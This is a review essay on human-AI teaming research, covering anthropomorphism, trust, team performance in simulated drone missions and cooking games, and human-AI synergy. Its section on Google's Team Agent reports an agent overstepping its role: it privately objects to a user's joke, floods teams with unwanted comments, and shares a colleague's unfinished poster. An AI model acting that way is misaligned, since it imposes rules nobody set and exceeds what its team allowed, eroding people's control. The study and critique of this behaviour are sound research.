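Some researchers have studied human-likeness by observing what people say. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 22 pairs flew the simulated drone as navigator and photographer for ten missions. They believed their pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was an experimenter with a restricted vocabulary. The pilot sometimes gave wrong information or did the wrong thing, and in the last mission a staged cyber-attack made it head for enemy territory while claiming to follow orders.

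Two experimenters coded the chat as it came in. Personifying language included calling the pilot "he" or "she", saying "please" and asking what it felt, while objectifying language included calling it "it" or "the synthetic agent". Objectifying language became more common between the first mission and the last. Personifying language declined between the second mission and the ninth, then jumped during the cyber-attack. The photographer, who had to negotiate with the pilot at every target, also trusted it less by the end.

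Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could monitor such language for signs of falling trust and have the agent apologise or explain itself when they appear. Their results are too weak to support this, because the overall tests for change across the missions were not significant and the trends appear only when particular pairs of missions are compared. Both kinds of language also rose together during the attack, so neither is a simple measure of trust. There are other reasons for these word choices, too. People say "please" to get an answer, and the photographer may have written "it" because it is shorter than "the pilot". A manager who hears staff call an agent "she" therefore learns little about how carefully they check its work.

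### Contrasts that remain untested

Sorting the experiments by what the researchers varied and measured shows where evidence is missing. A dash means they did not report that outcome.

| What varied | Study | Trust or attitude | Blame | Checking | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title: AI employee or tool | Wiles and colleagues | More comfortable managing an AI employee | Moved to the AI in firms with agents on a chart | Worse in those firms; no average effect | – |
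| Title: teammate or tool | Walliser | Better | – | – | No significant difference |
| Team building | Walliser | Better | – | – | Better |
| Autonomy | Müller and colleagues | More like a team, up to partial autonomy | – | – | – |
| Face, greeting and rank | *Low-rank human-like agents* | More advice accepted from human-like and junior agents | More for senior human-like agents than junior ones | – | – |
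| Voice | Westby and colleagues | No significant difference | – | – | No significant difference |
| Personality | Ju and Aral | Depended on the pairing | – | – | Depended on the pairing |

Only one of these experiments counted the errors that people found in an agent's work, and it varied the agent's title rather than giving it a face, a voice or a personality. A designer who wants to know whether a friendly voice makes a pharmacist overlook a wrong dose therefore has to guess from studies of trust, and the trust people report in a questionnaire may not predict how well they check an agent's work. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which a human-like appearance raised people's reported trust in an adviser without changing how they acted on its advice.

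No study here has separately tested the elements that Wiles and colleagues combined, either. One group of managers could review work by "ALEX-3, an AI tool" and another could review work by an unnamed AI employee, with the same length of service in both stories. That would show whether the name or the job title weakens their review, if either does. A large firm could test the effect of the organisation chart itself by adding its agents to the charts of randomly chosen departments and leaving them off the others for a few months. The managers would then be reviewing real work that they had to answer for, instead of spending 20 minutes on documents from an imaginary firm.

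Wiles and colleagues advise firms to give every agent a human owner who answers for its work, and to set minimum standards for review. This remedy is also untested, though it is sound for legal and moral reasons whatever effect the label has. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts already knew that it reported to them, yet those at firms with agents on the organization chart still took less of the responsibility. Firms may need to add something more concrete than an owner's name, such as a record of which errors the owner let through.

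## How an agent in the team changes relations among its people

Most experiments on agents' names, titles and voices measure how people treat the agent. But the people on a team also rely on each other for information, help and encouragement, and adding an agent may change how much of these they give one another. Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence on this.

### What researchers believed in 2024

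Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, reviewed the research and found that adding an AI teammate often made coordination, communication and trust worse. Drone crews with a software pilot coordinated worse than all-human crews, even novice ones, and their members volunteered and requested less information. When an agent replaced a person in a video game, the remaining people made less effort. Trust usually grows as a human team works together, but trust in an AI teammate tended to fall because people overestimated the AI at first.

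Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The review found only two studies that compared teams with different mixes of people and AI. In the first, by Musick and colleagues, participants complained that the AI made it harder to build a shared picture of the task. But their teammates were all people, so the complaint mainly reflects what participants believed about their teammates. The second used a simulated emergency, and Schmutz and colleagues report that mixed teams performed worst. However, the abstract of *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that all-human teams did worse than mixed ones and that all-AI teams did best.

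Schmutz and colleagues also pointed out that most research on trust looked at one person and one AI, and they asked for studies of real teams in organisations. Two studies from 2026 partly fill these gaps. One measured how people in a group responded to each other when an agent was present, and the other followed existing workplace teams as they started working with an agent.

### Two students and an artificial peer

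In autumn 2025, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked 33 small groups of undergraduates to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain to a stranded climber as a storm approached. The groups had about 18 minutes in a text chat, where everyone used a random nickname. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route.

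*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, compared 17 groups of three students with 16 groups of two students and an agent. The agent, called Clever Lamarr, was built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It had the persona of a fellow student and instructions to avoid the "happy to help" manner of a chatbot.

The researchers used software to measure how the content of each person's messages related to what that person and the others had already written. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), Clever Lamarr contributed the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained significantly less new information than the students' did. The students still picked up on its contributions about as much as on each other's.

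The table compares the students in the two kinds of group.

| Measure | What it captures | With the agent | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | How much a student picks up on what teammates have written | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | How much teammates pick up on what the student has written | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Participation | How much each student contributes | Lower | Higher |
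| New information | How much fresh content the student adds | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Belonging | Feeling valued, accepted and connected (survey) | 4.58 | 5.27 |
| Status | Feeling that members share voice and influence equally (survey) | Lower | Higher |

Responsivity and social impact were each about a third lower in groups with the agent. The students still had their own ideas but built on one another's less. The difference in status was significant, while the difference in belonging was borderline after correction for testing several outcomes.

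The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group widened during the discussion, and concluded that the negative effect was immediate. With 33 groups, though, they could easily have missed a gradual change.

### Was it the persona?

The experiment can't show that the persona caused any of this, because the two kinds of group differed in at least four ways. One kind included an AI, which had a peer's name and manner, talked more than anyone else, and took the place of a third student.

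Group size alone could matter, since a student working with Clever Lamarr had only one other person to respond to instead of two. The number of people in a team also seems to affect whether they feel part of it. An article from the University of Arizona on how people identify with human-AI teams reports that pairs of one person and one AI still had problems when larger teams did not, and that people need at least one human peer.

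In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the consultant Scott Graffius (2026) says he thinks the study shows the harm done by a talkative agent with little of substance to say and no defined role, not by AI teammates in general. This is plausible, and it fits the study's finding that students felt less valued in groups where the agent took up more of the conversation, a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be strong or negligible. As Graffius notes, the researchers never varied how much the agent talked, so the causation could also run the other way, with the agent talking more because the students had little to say to each other.

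A better test would put three students in every group. Some groups would have no agent, some an agent with a plain label such as "discussion software", and some Clever Lamarr. Both agents would be limited to the same number of messages. Comparing the first two kinds of group would show the effect of having an agent, and comparing the last two would show the effect of its persona.

The closest thing to such a test is *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), which analysed team conversations. These probably come from Westby and colleagues' Puzzle Master experiment, since the design and the number of teams match. Every team had an agent, and the teams differed only in the agent's voice and the quality of its clues.

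All the teams tended to discuss whatever the agent had just mentioned. They also began to use its words for things, such as "gems" where they had been saying "diamonds". After a clue, the share of mentions that used the agent's term rose by about 14 percentage points when the agent had a human voice, but only about 3 when it had a robotic one. 77% of participants did not consider the agent a member of the team, so an agent can evidently influence how people talk to each other even when most of them don't consider it a teammate.

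The voice may also have affected how close the people felt to each other. Riedl and colleagues judged closeness from pronouns, on the theory that close-knit groups say "we" more. When the clues were bad, teams with the robotic voice seemed the most united, while teams with the human voice rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can easily unite against a useless machine but find it harder to exclude something that sounds like a person.

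The explanation is appealing but rests on little data. The comparison adds up pronouns across five teams for each combination, so one talkative team could have produced much of the difference. A survey about shared understanding showed a similar pattern, but the analysis appears to have treated the 69 participants as independent even though they had worked in 20 teams.

### Changes over several weeks

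A harmful effect that appears within 18 minutes may not last. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through weekly sessions with an agent called Alex Ivy and analysed four of the sessions. This time the software held the agent to about 30% of the turns, slightly more than an equal share of about 25% in a team with roughly three students.

Nine teams had a version of Alex Ivy that asked "what if" questions when everyone agreed too quickly. The other eight had a supportive version, which invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but wasn't allowed to propose solutions. Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But students who worked with it rated their teams lower than the other students did at first, and higher by the end, on how well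 they combined ideas and handled disagreements.

The agent may have slowly taught these teams to include everyone. Or the students may have bonded over having to put up with it, much as the puzzle teams may have united against a robotic voice. The second explanation has some support, because the teams that found the agent least helpful improved the most. But the study had too few teams to separate the two explanations, and no all-human teams to show whether either version of the agent was better than having none. It also measured collaboration with only three survey questions, not a test of the teams' work.

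These results qualify the review's account of trust. Helpfulness ratings rose and fell with how much Alex Ivy contributed in a session, rather than simply declining as the students got to know it. Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict the ratings.

An agent's initiative can also affect a person's standing. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants saw a competent AI as a boss when it often stepped in, and thought it diminished the role of the human team lead. They saw an equally competent AI as a teammate when it stepped in less often.

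An agent may change relations among people even if it isn't part of their team. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 desk workers that linked asking AI instead of a colleague with a drop of at least 20% in trust and coordination. A survey can't show which came first, and people who already distrust their colleagues have a good reason to ask a chatbot. But if asking AI does cause the drop, removing an agent's name and persona would not be enough to prevent it.

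### Team Agent at Google

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that worked in more than 20 existing teams at Google for five months. Unlike students in a chat room, the members of these teams had a history together and jobs to protect. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

Team Agent had its own account and could take part in group chats, edit documents, file software bugs and schedule meetings. People could call on it by tagging it, and it could also act without being asked. Its instructions gave it a friendly, sociable persona so that people would treat it as a teammate.

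Google built the agent and employs everyone who wrote the study, including some of the agent's developers. The interviewers did not help design the agent, and they controlled the recruitment, questions and analysis. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations, and reviewed the paper after it was written. Participants may still have held back criticism of their employer's product, though many were blunt.

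Opinions ranged from "lifesaver" to something people had to manage or ignore. Qadri and colleagues sort the problems into three kinds.

The first concerned how teams work. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, including old drafts and rough notes. In one team, it found documents that didn't match and commented many times that they were wrong or needed updating. The next morning, developers had to stop their own work to deal with the resulting notifications.

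People disagreed about whether the agent should be friendly or comment on their behaviour. When someone made a sarcastic joke in a team chat, the agent took it seriously and sent a private message objecting to the language and mood. One participant was "freaked" out, and another felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained.

But some participants valued the same qualities. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member said its personality made it more trustworthy than a "beep boop type thing". An engineering lead on another team told the agent in front of everyone to "stop talking", and the agent replied privately that it would prefer to get such feedback offline. The lead was impressed enough to share the message, and a colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

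These reactions show that some people like working with a human-like agent, but not that their teams work better. Alexandra Harris-Watson told Purdue University in January 2026 that research had not yet found a benefit from calling AI agents teammates.

The remaining problem was that the agent took initiative people didn't want. One participant started getting private messages from it and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Team Agent could only message people on a list the team had approved, but this doesn't give people a sense of control if they don't know about the list. Another participant said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," and felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us".

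### What happened between colleagues

Several of the incidents affected how people at Google dealt with each other. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent would reply, and colleagues would assume the problem was being handled. One participant called this a "bystander effect" and said the agent wasn't actually helping. This might also explain the lower responsivity in the student groups, where the agent's messages may have replaced replies from people.

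The agent also mistook lively debate for conflict and proposed meetings to resolve it. Someone then had to turn down a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent couldn't see. One participant suspected that everyone was using the team chat less.

The agent also sometimes brought people together. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted in the chat a month earlier and that had gone unnoticed, and the lead approved it. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent persuaded two who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread.

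These findings come from the recollections of 17 people, four of whom had used the agent for only a week. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews can't show how common each problem was. The teams and the agent exchanged over 41,000 messages, but the study did not measure how often colleagues replied to one another before and after the agent arrived. Google's records could be used to make that comparison, which would test for the displacement that Nixon's group found in students.

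It also did not compare the friendly agent with an impersonal one, but the incidents give some idea of which problems depend on the persona. A nameless program that left the same comments on old documents would have wasted the same morning. Praise and emojis, however, bothered people because they came from something acting like a friend. The message about the sarcastic joke combined the two problems. The agent misunderstood the joke, but some participants would have objected even if it had understood, because they thought only a manager should give that kind of feedback.

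### Permissions, conduct and earned autonomy

Qadri and colleagues think "tool" and "teammate" both describe an agent like this poorly. They would treat it as a new kind of member of the organisation, with its own rules. Their main proposals address different problems.

| Proposal | What would change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific permissions | The agent gets its own access rights, and people can see and undo what it did | Missing context, by limiting the damage |
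| Tests in real workflows | Developers check how the agent behaves in actual team situations | Missing context |
| Code of conduct, with settings for each team | The organisation sets limits on behaviour such as praise and feedback, and teams adjust the persona | Mostly human-likeness |
| A defined place in the hierarchy | Everyone knows who directs the agent and who answers for it | Unclear authority |
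| Autonomy earned in steps | The agent starts with limited freedom to act and gets more as it proves itself | Missing context |
| Consent from the team | Teams decide whether to have the agent | Loss of control |

Team Agent's access worked much like a human colleague's, which assumes that it has a colleague's discretion. One participant had stored an unfinished poster in a team folder. When someone asked how the poster was going, the agent posted the link to everyone. A person with the same access would probably have known to wait. Separate permissions could let an agent read a file but not share it, though each restriction also makes the agent less useful. Google had already stopped Team Agent from using private conversations in group chats, and one participant complained that a good programme manager tactfully uses what they hear in private when talking to the group.

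A code of conduct could ban comments on people's tone, which would have prevented the message about the joke even if the agent could not detect sarcasm. Settings for each team are harder to get right because teammates may want different things. One manager liked the idea of an agent that would point out bad behaviour when no employee dared to.

Giving an agent more autonomy in steps copies the way people come to trust a new employee. Some teams did this unprompted, giving the agent low-risk jobs in internal chats where they could correct its mistakes. But an agent's skill at one task is a weaker guide to its other skills than a person's usually is. Participants described an agent that was excellent at debugging and still got "all the social norms wrong", so a good debugging record is little evidence that an agent can judge when to interrupt a conversation. Teams would do better to grant freedom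 separately for each kind of action. They would also need to review it whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions, because the agent may then behave differently.

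## Team performance with agents in simulated missions and cooperative games

The interviews at Google show how an agent can hinder a team, but not whether teams got more or less done with one. To measure that, researchers use simulated missions and cooperative games, which produce a score. They can also change one thing about an agent, such as its speed, and check whether the score changes.

### How a drone crew earns its score

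Much of the evidence on larger teams comes from the drone simulator with a navigator, photographer and pilot, where Cohen and colleagues also tracked personifying language. In the main experiment, each crew flew five missions of 11 or 12 targets. Crews started every mission with 1,000 points and lost points for time spent with a warning or alarm showing, for missing targets and for taking good photographs too slowly. The rate of good photographs counted most.

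A separate score, target-processing efficiency, depends on how long the drone stays within range of a target before the crew gets a good picture. It is more sensitive to teamwork, because the drone has to stay in range whenever a crew member is waiting for information.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants. The pilot was either the software agent, a human novice or an experimenter who knew the task well. The averages below come from the 2016 project report by Cooke and colleagues.

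| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot performed as well as crews with a novice pilot. The difference in team score was not significant, but ten crews of each kind are too few to show that their performance was equal. The software pilot did its own job worse than the novices, and its crews took longer on each target. Its crews could still score respectably because the team score depends mostly on photographs, while the pilot's score is based only on alarms, warnings, and errors in route and course.

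Before it worked with people, the software pilot averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple programs as teammates, well above the human novices. Part of the drop to 608 with human teammates may have been technical, since in four missions the software stopped responding even to clear and timely messages. But people are also harder to work with than simple programs, even when they have a template for writing to the pilot, as they did here. The software pilot's score fell between the first mission and the fourth, while the novices' scores rose.

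Only the crews with an expert pilot improved their team scores over the missions. Their odds of dealing with an unexpected event, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews. The expert followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right moment. Cooke and colleagues suggest that a program could play this part in training and teach people to coordinate without explicit instruction. That is plausible, but the expert was also better at flying, and nobody tested whether the others kept their good habits after the expert left. Giving the same script to a novice pilot would show how much of the gain came from communication.

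### Telling teammates what they are about to need

Researchers who study these crews distinguish *pushing* information, or sending it before anyone asks, from *pulling* it, or asking for it. In an earlier experiment with the simulator, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message. At that rate, a question and its answer take about 21 seconds plus typing time, and an unrequested update takes about half as long. Someone who pushes information has to anticipate what a teammate will need and when.

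People in the all-human crews seem to have learned to do this. In novice crews, questions about what teammates were doing fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, and in crews with an expert they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. In crews with the software pilot, the number stayed between five and six. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as asking for information more than they offered it, but the counts fit the 2024 review by Schmutz and colleagues, which found that such crews did less of both than all-human crews. Crews with the software pilot also had to repeat requests more often.

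*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, attributes human-agent crews' trouble with unexpected events partly to agents' failure to anticipate. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examined how failures affect trust and how much information teammates volunteer. Thirty crews, each made up of two participants and an "AI" pilot played by an experimenter following a script, flew one normal mission and then four with failures such as blank displays. During the failures, the two participants volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more. Both measures declined between the participants and the pilot.

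The script made this result likely, because it had the pilot ignore misspelled messages and never volunteer information. One of the failures was a staged hijacking of the drone, so the fall in trust is unsurprising. The experiment shows that people direct their effort towards teammates who respond. Researchers would need to add crews whose pilot warns them about the failures to find out whether an agent that anticipates problems would keep their cooperation.

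### Why an agent trained with copies of itself can fail with people

An agent learning to play a game usually needs far more practice than people could give it, so developers often have it play with copies of itself. This method, called *self-play*, produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explained why self-play works less well in cooperative games.

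Their explanation uses two small games in which the agent moves and a person then responds. In the competitive game, the agent picks the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7, so wrongly expecting perfect play does it no harm. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the option that would earn both players 8 points if the person responded perfectly, but if the person makes a mistake, they both get 1.

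Agents trained with copies of themselves can also settle on signals that no one else understands. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Some agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. Because this works between copies, training does not discourage it.

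Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. Sometimes one cook is better placed to add the last onion and the other to serve. If the agent is the one better placed to serve, a self-play agent acts as if the person will add the onion. If the person goes to get a dish instead, both do the same job and the pot stays unfilled.

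The researchers built an alternative in four steps:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 recordings for each kitchen.
2. They divided the recordings in two and trained a separate program on each half to imitate the human players.
3. They trained an agent by trial and error with one of the imitators as its partner.
4. They tested the agent with the other imitator, and then with real people.

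Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse when paired with the test imitator. The agent trained with an imitator did much better with the test imitator. It also outscored the self-play agents with real people in most kitchens, though the gap was smaller and significant only in some. The imitators predicted real people's actions poorly, so even a rough model of a human partner was better than assuming that the partner was perfect or identical to the agent.

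A rough human model did not help every kind of agent. A program that planned its moves in advance could do much worse with one than without, because it got stuck when its partner didn't behave as predicted.

### A partner that people can follow

In Hanabi, people may prefer a partner they can understand even if it does not raise the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with an agent that followed hand-written rules and with one that had learned the game. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that this agent was SmartBot, which uses common human conventions.

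Neither kind of agent was yet as good a partner as another person. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports a best average score of 15 out of 25 for a rule-based agent playing Hanabi with people. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

Predictability is a reasonable explanation for the preference. People can usually tell what SmartBot's hints mean, as coactive design would require, whereas a learned agent may give a hint for a reason that no human player would guess. But the agents also differed in other ways, and people didn't score more points with the agent they preferred. The preference could still matter outside the laboratory, where people can stop using an agent they dislike.

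People can foresee an agent's moves even if it does not play like a person. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a separate program to *Overcooked* that predicts the agent's next few moves and shows them on the screen as a trail of fading arrows. The virtual arm that let the Atlas robot's operator check a movement in advance used the same approach.

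### The same agent at human speed

Timing can harm cooperation even when each move is sensible. An *Overcooked* agent can act on every frame of the game, far faster than anyone can press a key. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested a self-play agent at full speed with 91 people. They then slowed the agent to intervals taken from human play and tested it with 85 others. For comparison, they also tested 62 pairs of people and paired the agent with a copy of itself at each speed. Every pair played 20 rounds.

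Mixed human-AI pairs delivered fewer soups than the better of the two unmixed kinds, all-human or all-AI. They delivered 13% as many at full speed and 75% as many at human speed.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates the improvement, because slowing the agent also lowered the agent pairs' score, which is the baseline for the ratio. Two copies of the agent delivered about as many soups as two people did at human speed, and more at full speed. If they had delivered three times as many at full speed, a ratio of 0.13 would equal 0.39 of the human pairs' total, and slowing the agent would have roughly doubled the mixed pairs' deliveries, not multiplied them by nearly six. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent changed how the pairs divided the work without improving their overall performance.

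The division of work changed with the agent's speed. With the fast agent, people did more than half of every kind of task, although their partner could act much more often. The work was more evenly shared with the slow agent, which concentrated on onions while people did more of the plating and serving.

The faster agent may have done less because it had trained only with a partner that moved at its own speed. A person who took several frames to turn around was unlike any partner it had trained with. A developer could slow the agent down, as in this experiment, or train it with partners of many speeds, which Roessling and colleagues recommend as the next step. Slowing it is simpler but gives up any advantage its speed might have brought.

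### An agent that works out how its partner plays

An agent that acts at the right speed still has to infer what its partner is trying to do. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that does this during the game. Its developers recorded many software agents playing *Overcooked* together and used a neural network to sort their styles of play into a few types. They then trained TALENTS with simulated partners of every type, so that it learned a suitable response to each.

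When TALENTS meets a new partner, it starts by giving every type equal weight. Each type predicts the partner's next move. After the partner moves, TALENTS increases the weight of the types that predicted the move well, reduces the others, and plays the response to whichever type has the most weight. It then moves a small share of the weight back towards equality:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

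Here *K* is the number of types and *α* is the share that this step redistributes. In an invented example with two types, onion-fetchers and servers, a partner who has fetched onions for two minutes starts serving. The server type gives each new move a probability of 0.8 and the onion type gives it 0.1, so each move multiplies the odds in favour of "server" by eight. If the weight of "server" had shrunk to one in a million, TALENTS would need seven moves to rate "server" as the more likely type. With *α* at 0.02, the weight can't fall below 0.01, so three moves are enough.

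The developers tested this by swapping one software partner for another halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the redistribution failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

They then recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two other agents. One of these had also trained with a wide range of simulated partners but did not try to identify the type of its current partner. All three agents ran at human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. People also found TALENTS more fluent to work with and trusted it more than the simpler of the two alternatives.

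This is good evidence that an agent can become a better partner for people it has never played with, without human data and without a name, a voice or a personality. The evidence that inferring the strategy caused the improvement is less direct. TALENTS differed from the other agents in several parts of its training, and the developers tested it without the redistribution step only in games between programs. In a kitchen where each player could do only certain jobs, a simpler agent did better than TALENTS with software partners, probably because there was little to infer.

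### Does believing that a partner is an AI lower the score?

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, attribute poor performance to the presence of an AI itself. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Each had a different view. Ten teams consisted of three people. In twelve others, two people worked with "Alice", who was supposedly an advanced AI but was actually a practised experimenter with an altered voice. Alice controlled the speed.

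Over three sessions, all-human teams passed significantly more rings than teams whose speed pilot was an agent, Alice. The gap was absent for the largest rings and appeared as the rings got smaller. People working with Alice pressed their controls more often, talked less and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. Although the performance gap remained, they trusted Alice more with each session, and by the last one they rated it about as helpful as other teams rated their human speed pilot.

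Less talking can't be the main cause, because the gap was just as clear in rounds where the rules forbade talking. The design also doesn't show that the label "AI" was the cause. Qin and colleagues ran the two kinds of team in separate phases instead of assigning people at random. They also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams from the analysis because of absences or equipment faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Alice was also a different pilot, not only a supposed AI. An experienced pilot might choose to fly faster, which would leave teammates less time to line up with a small ring and force them to make more corrections.

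The drone experiment better isolated the effect of believing that a teammate is synthetic, because it varied only what crews heard about their pilot. All 20 pilots were human novices, and Cooke and colleagues randomly chose which crews to tell that their pilot was synthetic. Average team scores were almost identical, at 256 for those crews and 259 for the others. People who had heard that the pilot was synthetic were more likely to call the pilot a good team member and to want to work with the pilot again.

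This experiment is also flawed, because 90% of people said yes when the researchers asked afterwards whether they had suspected that the synthetic pilot was human, although the question may have prompted some of them. Text chat is also slower than steering a spacecraft together, so a moment's doubt about a partner would affect performance less. Still, the better-designed experiment found no effect on the score, and the spacecraft experiment is not strong enough evidence that people perform worse merely because they think a teammate is an AI.

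### What a few minutes with a stranger leave out

Participants spent four minutes with TALENTS, the drone crews had a day together, and Alice's teammates had three sessions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which used data from 94 people who played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners, points out that such brief contact is very different from a long partnership.

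Short tests favour agents that people can understand immediately. The Hanabi agents' private meaning for "red" would ruin a person's first game with them, but the person could learn it in a minute and might benefit from it for years. Colleagues also develop shortcuts that outsiders don't understand. An agent that seems a poor partner in the first game could therefore be the better one after a hundred games.

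Long practice could also expose the unpredictability that Klein and colleagues expected of adaptable agents. TALENTS infers its partner's strategy while the partner learns how TALENTS behaves, and each changes in response to the other. Four minutes may be too short for people to notice the unpredictability or be annoyed by it.

Mistakes in these games are also obvious immediately, as when a spacecraft misses a ring, but an agent's error in an invoice may go unnoticed for months. High scores in these tasks are therefore weak evidence that people would catch the errors of an agent working out of sight. The rules also set a shared goal, so players never have to argue about what the team should be doing, whereas people in most workplaces spend a good deal of time on this.

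Researchers could test the effect of practice in the laboratory by having the same people play with one agent every day for a month. Some would play with an agent that adapts to them, and others with one whose behavior stays fixed. Halfway through, the researchers could replace each agent with an updated version, as software companies regularly do, and measure how much of what the players had learned was still useful.

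## When people and AI together outperform the better of the two

Most of the experiments with drones and cooking games compare one kind of team with another, but someone deciding whether to form a team needs to know how well the person and the AI would each do alone. A team shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than either the person or the AI alone.

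Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that gave people advice from equally accurate AI systems on different tasks. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
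| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI made people much better at spotting fake reviews, but it would have made fewer mistakes alone. An organisation that measured only augmentation would count both tasks as successes. That may be the right measure where the law or safety requires a person to decide. Elsewhere, it leaves out the option of using the AI alone.

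### Why synergy is hard to achieve

A person and an AI can together outperform the better of the two only if they make different mistakes and can tell whose answer to use. Suppose they answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. Alone, the AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70.

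If the person always knew whom to believe, the pair would get 95 right. If the person tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed, the pair would get about 75, which is worse than the AI alone. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to choose correctly in more than 25 of the 40 disagreements.

If the numbers are swapped, so that the person is right in 25 of the disagreements and the AI in 15, a person who ignores the AI scores 80. That already equals the better of the two, and switching to the AI's answer when the AI is right raises the score further. People who mostly trust themselves therefore have a good chance of synergy when they are the better partner, but a poor one when the AI is.

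### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 results. Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

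g = *J* × (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person alone and the AI alone for synergy. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the baseline.

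| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

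On average, the AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The estimate of how much the AI helped may be too high, because journals appear to have favoured studies in which AI helped. There was no sign of such bias in the comparison with the better partner.

The difference between decisions and creative work was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the average effect in those tasks could still be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work leaves more room for dividing the job. For example, a person can have the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

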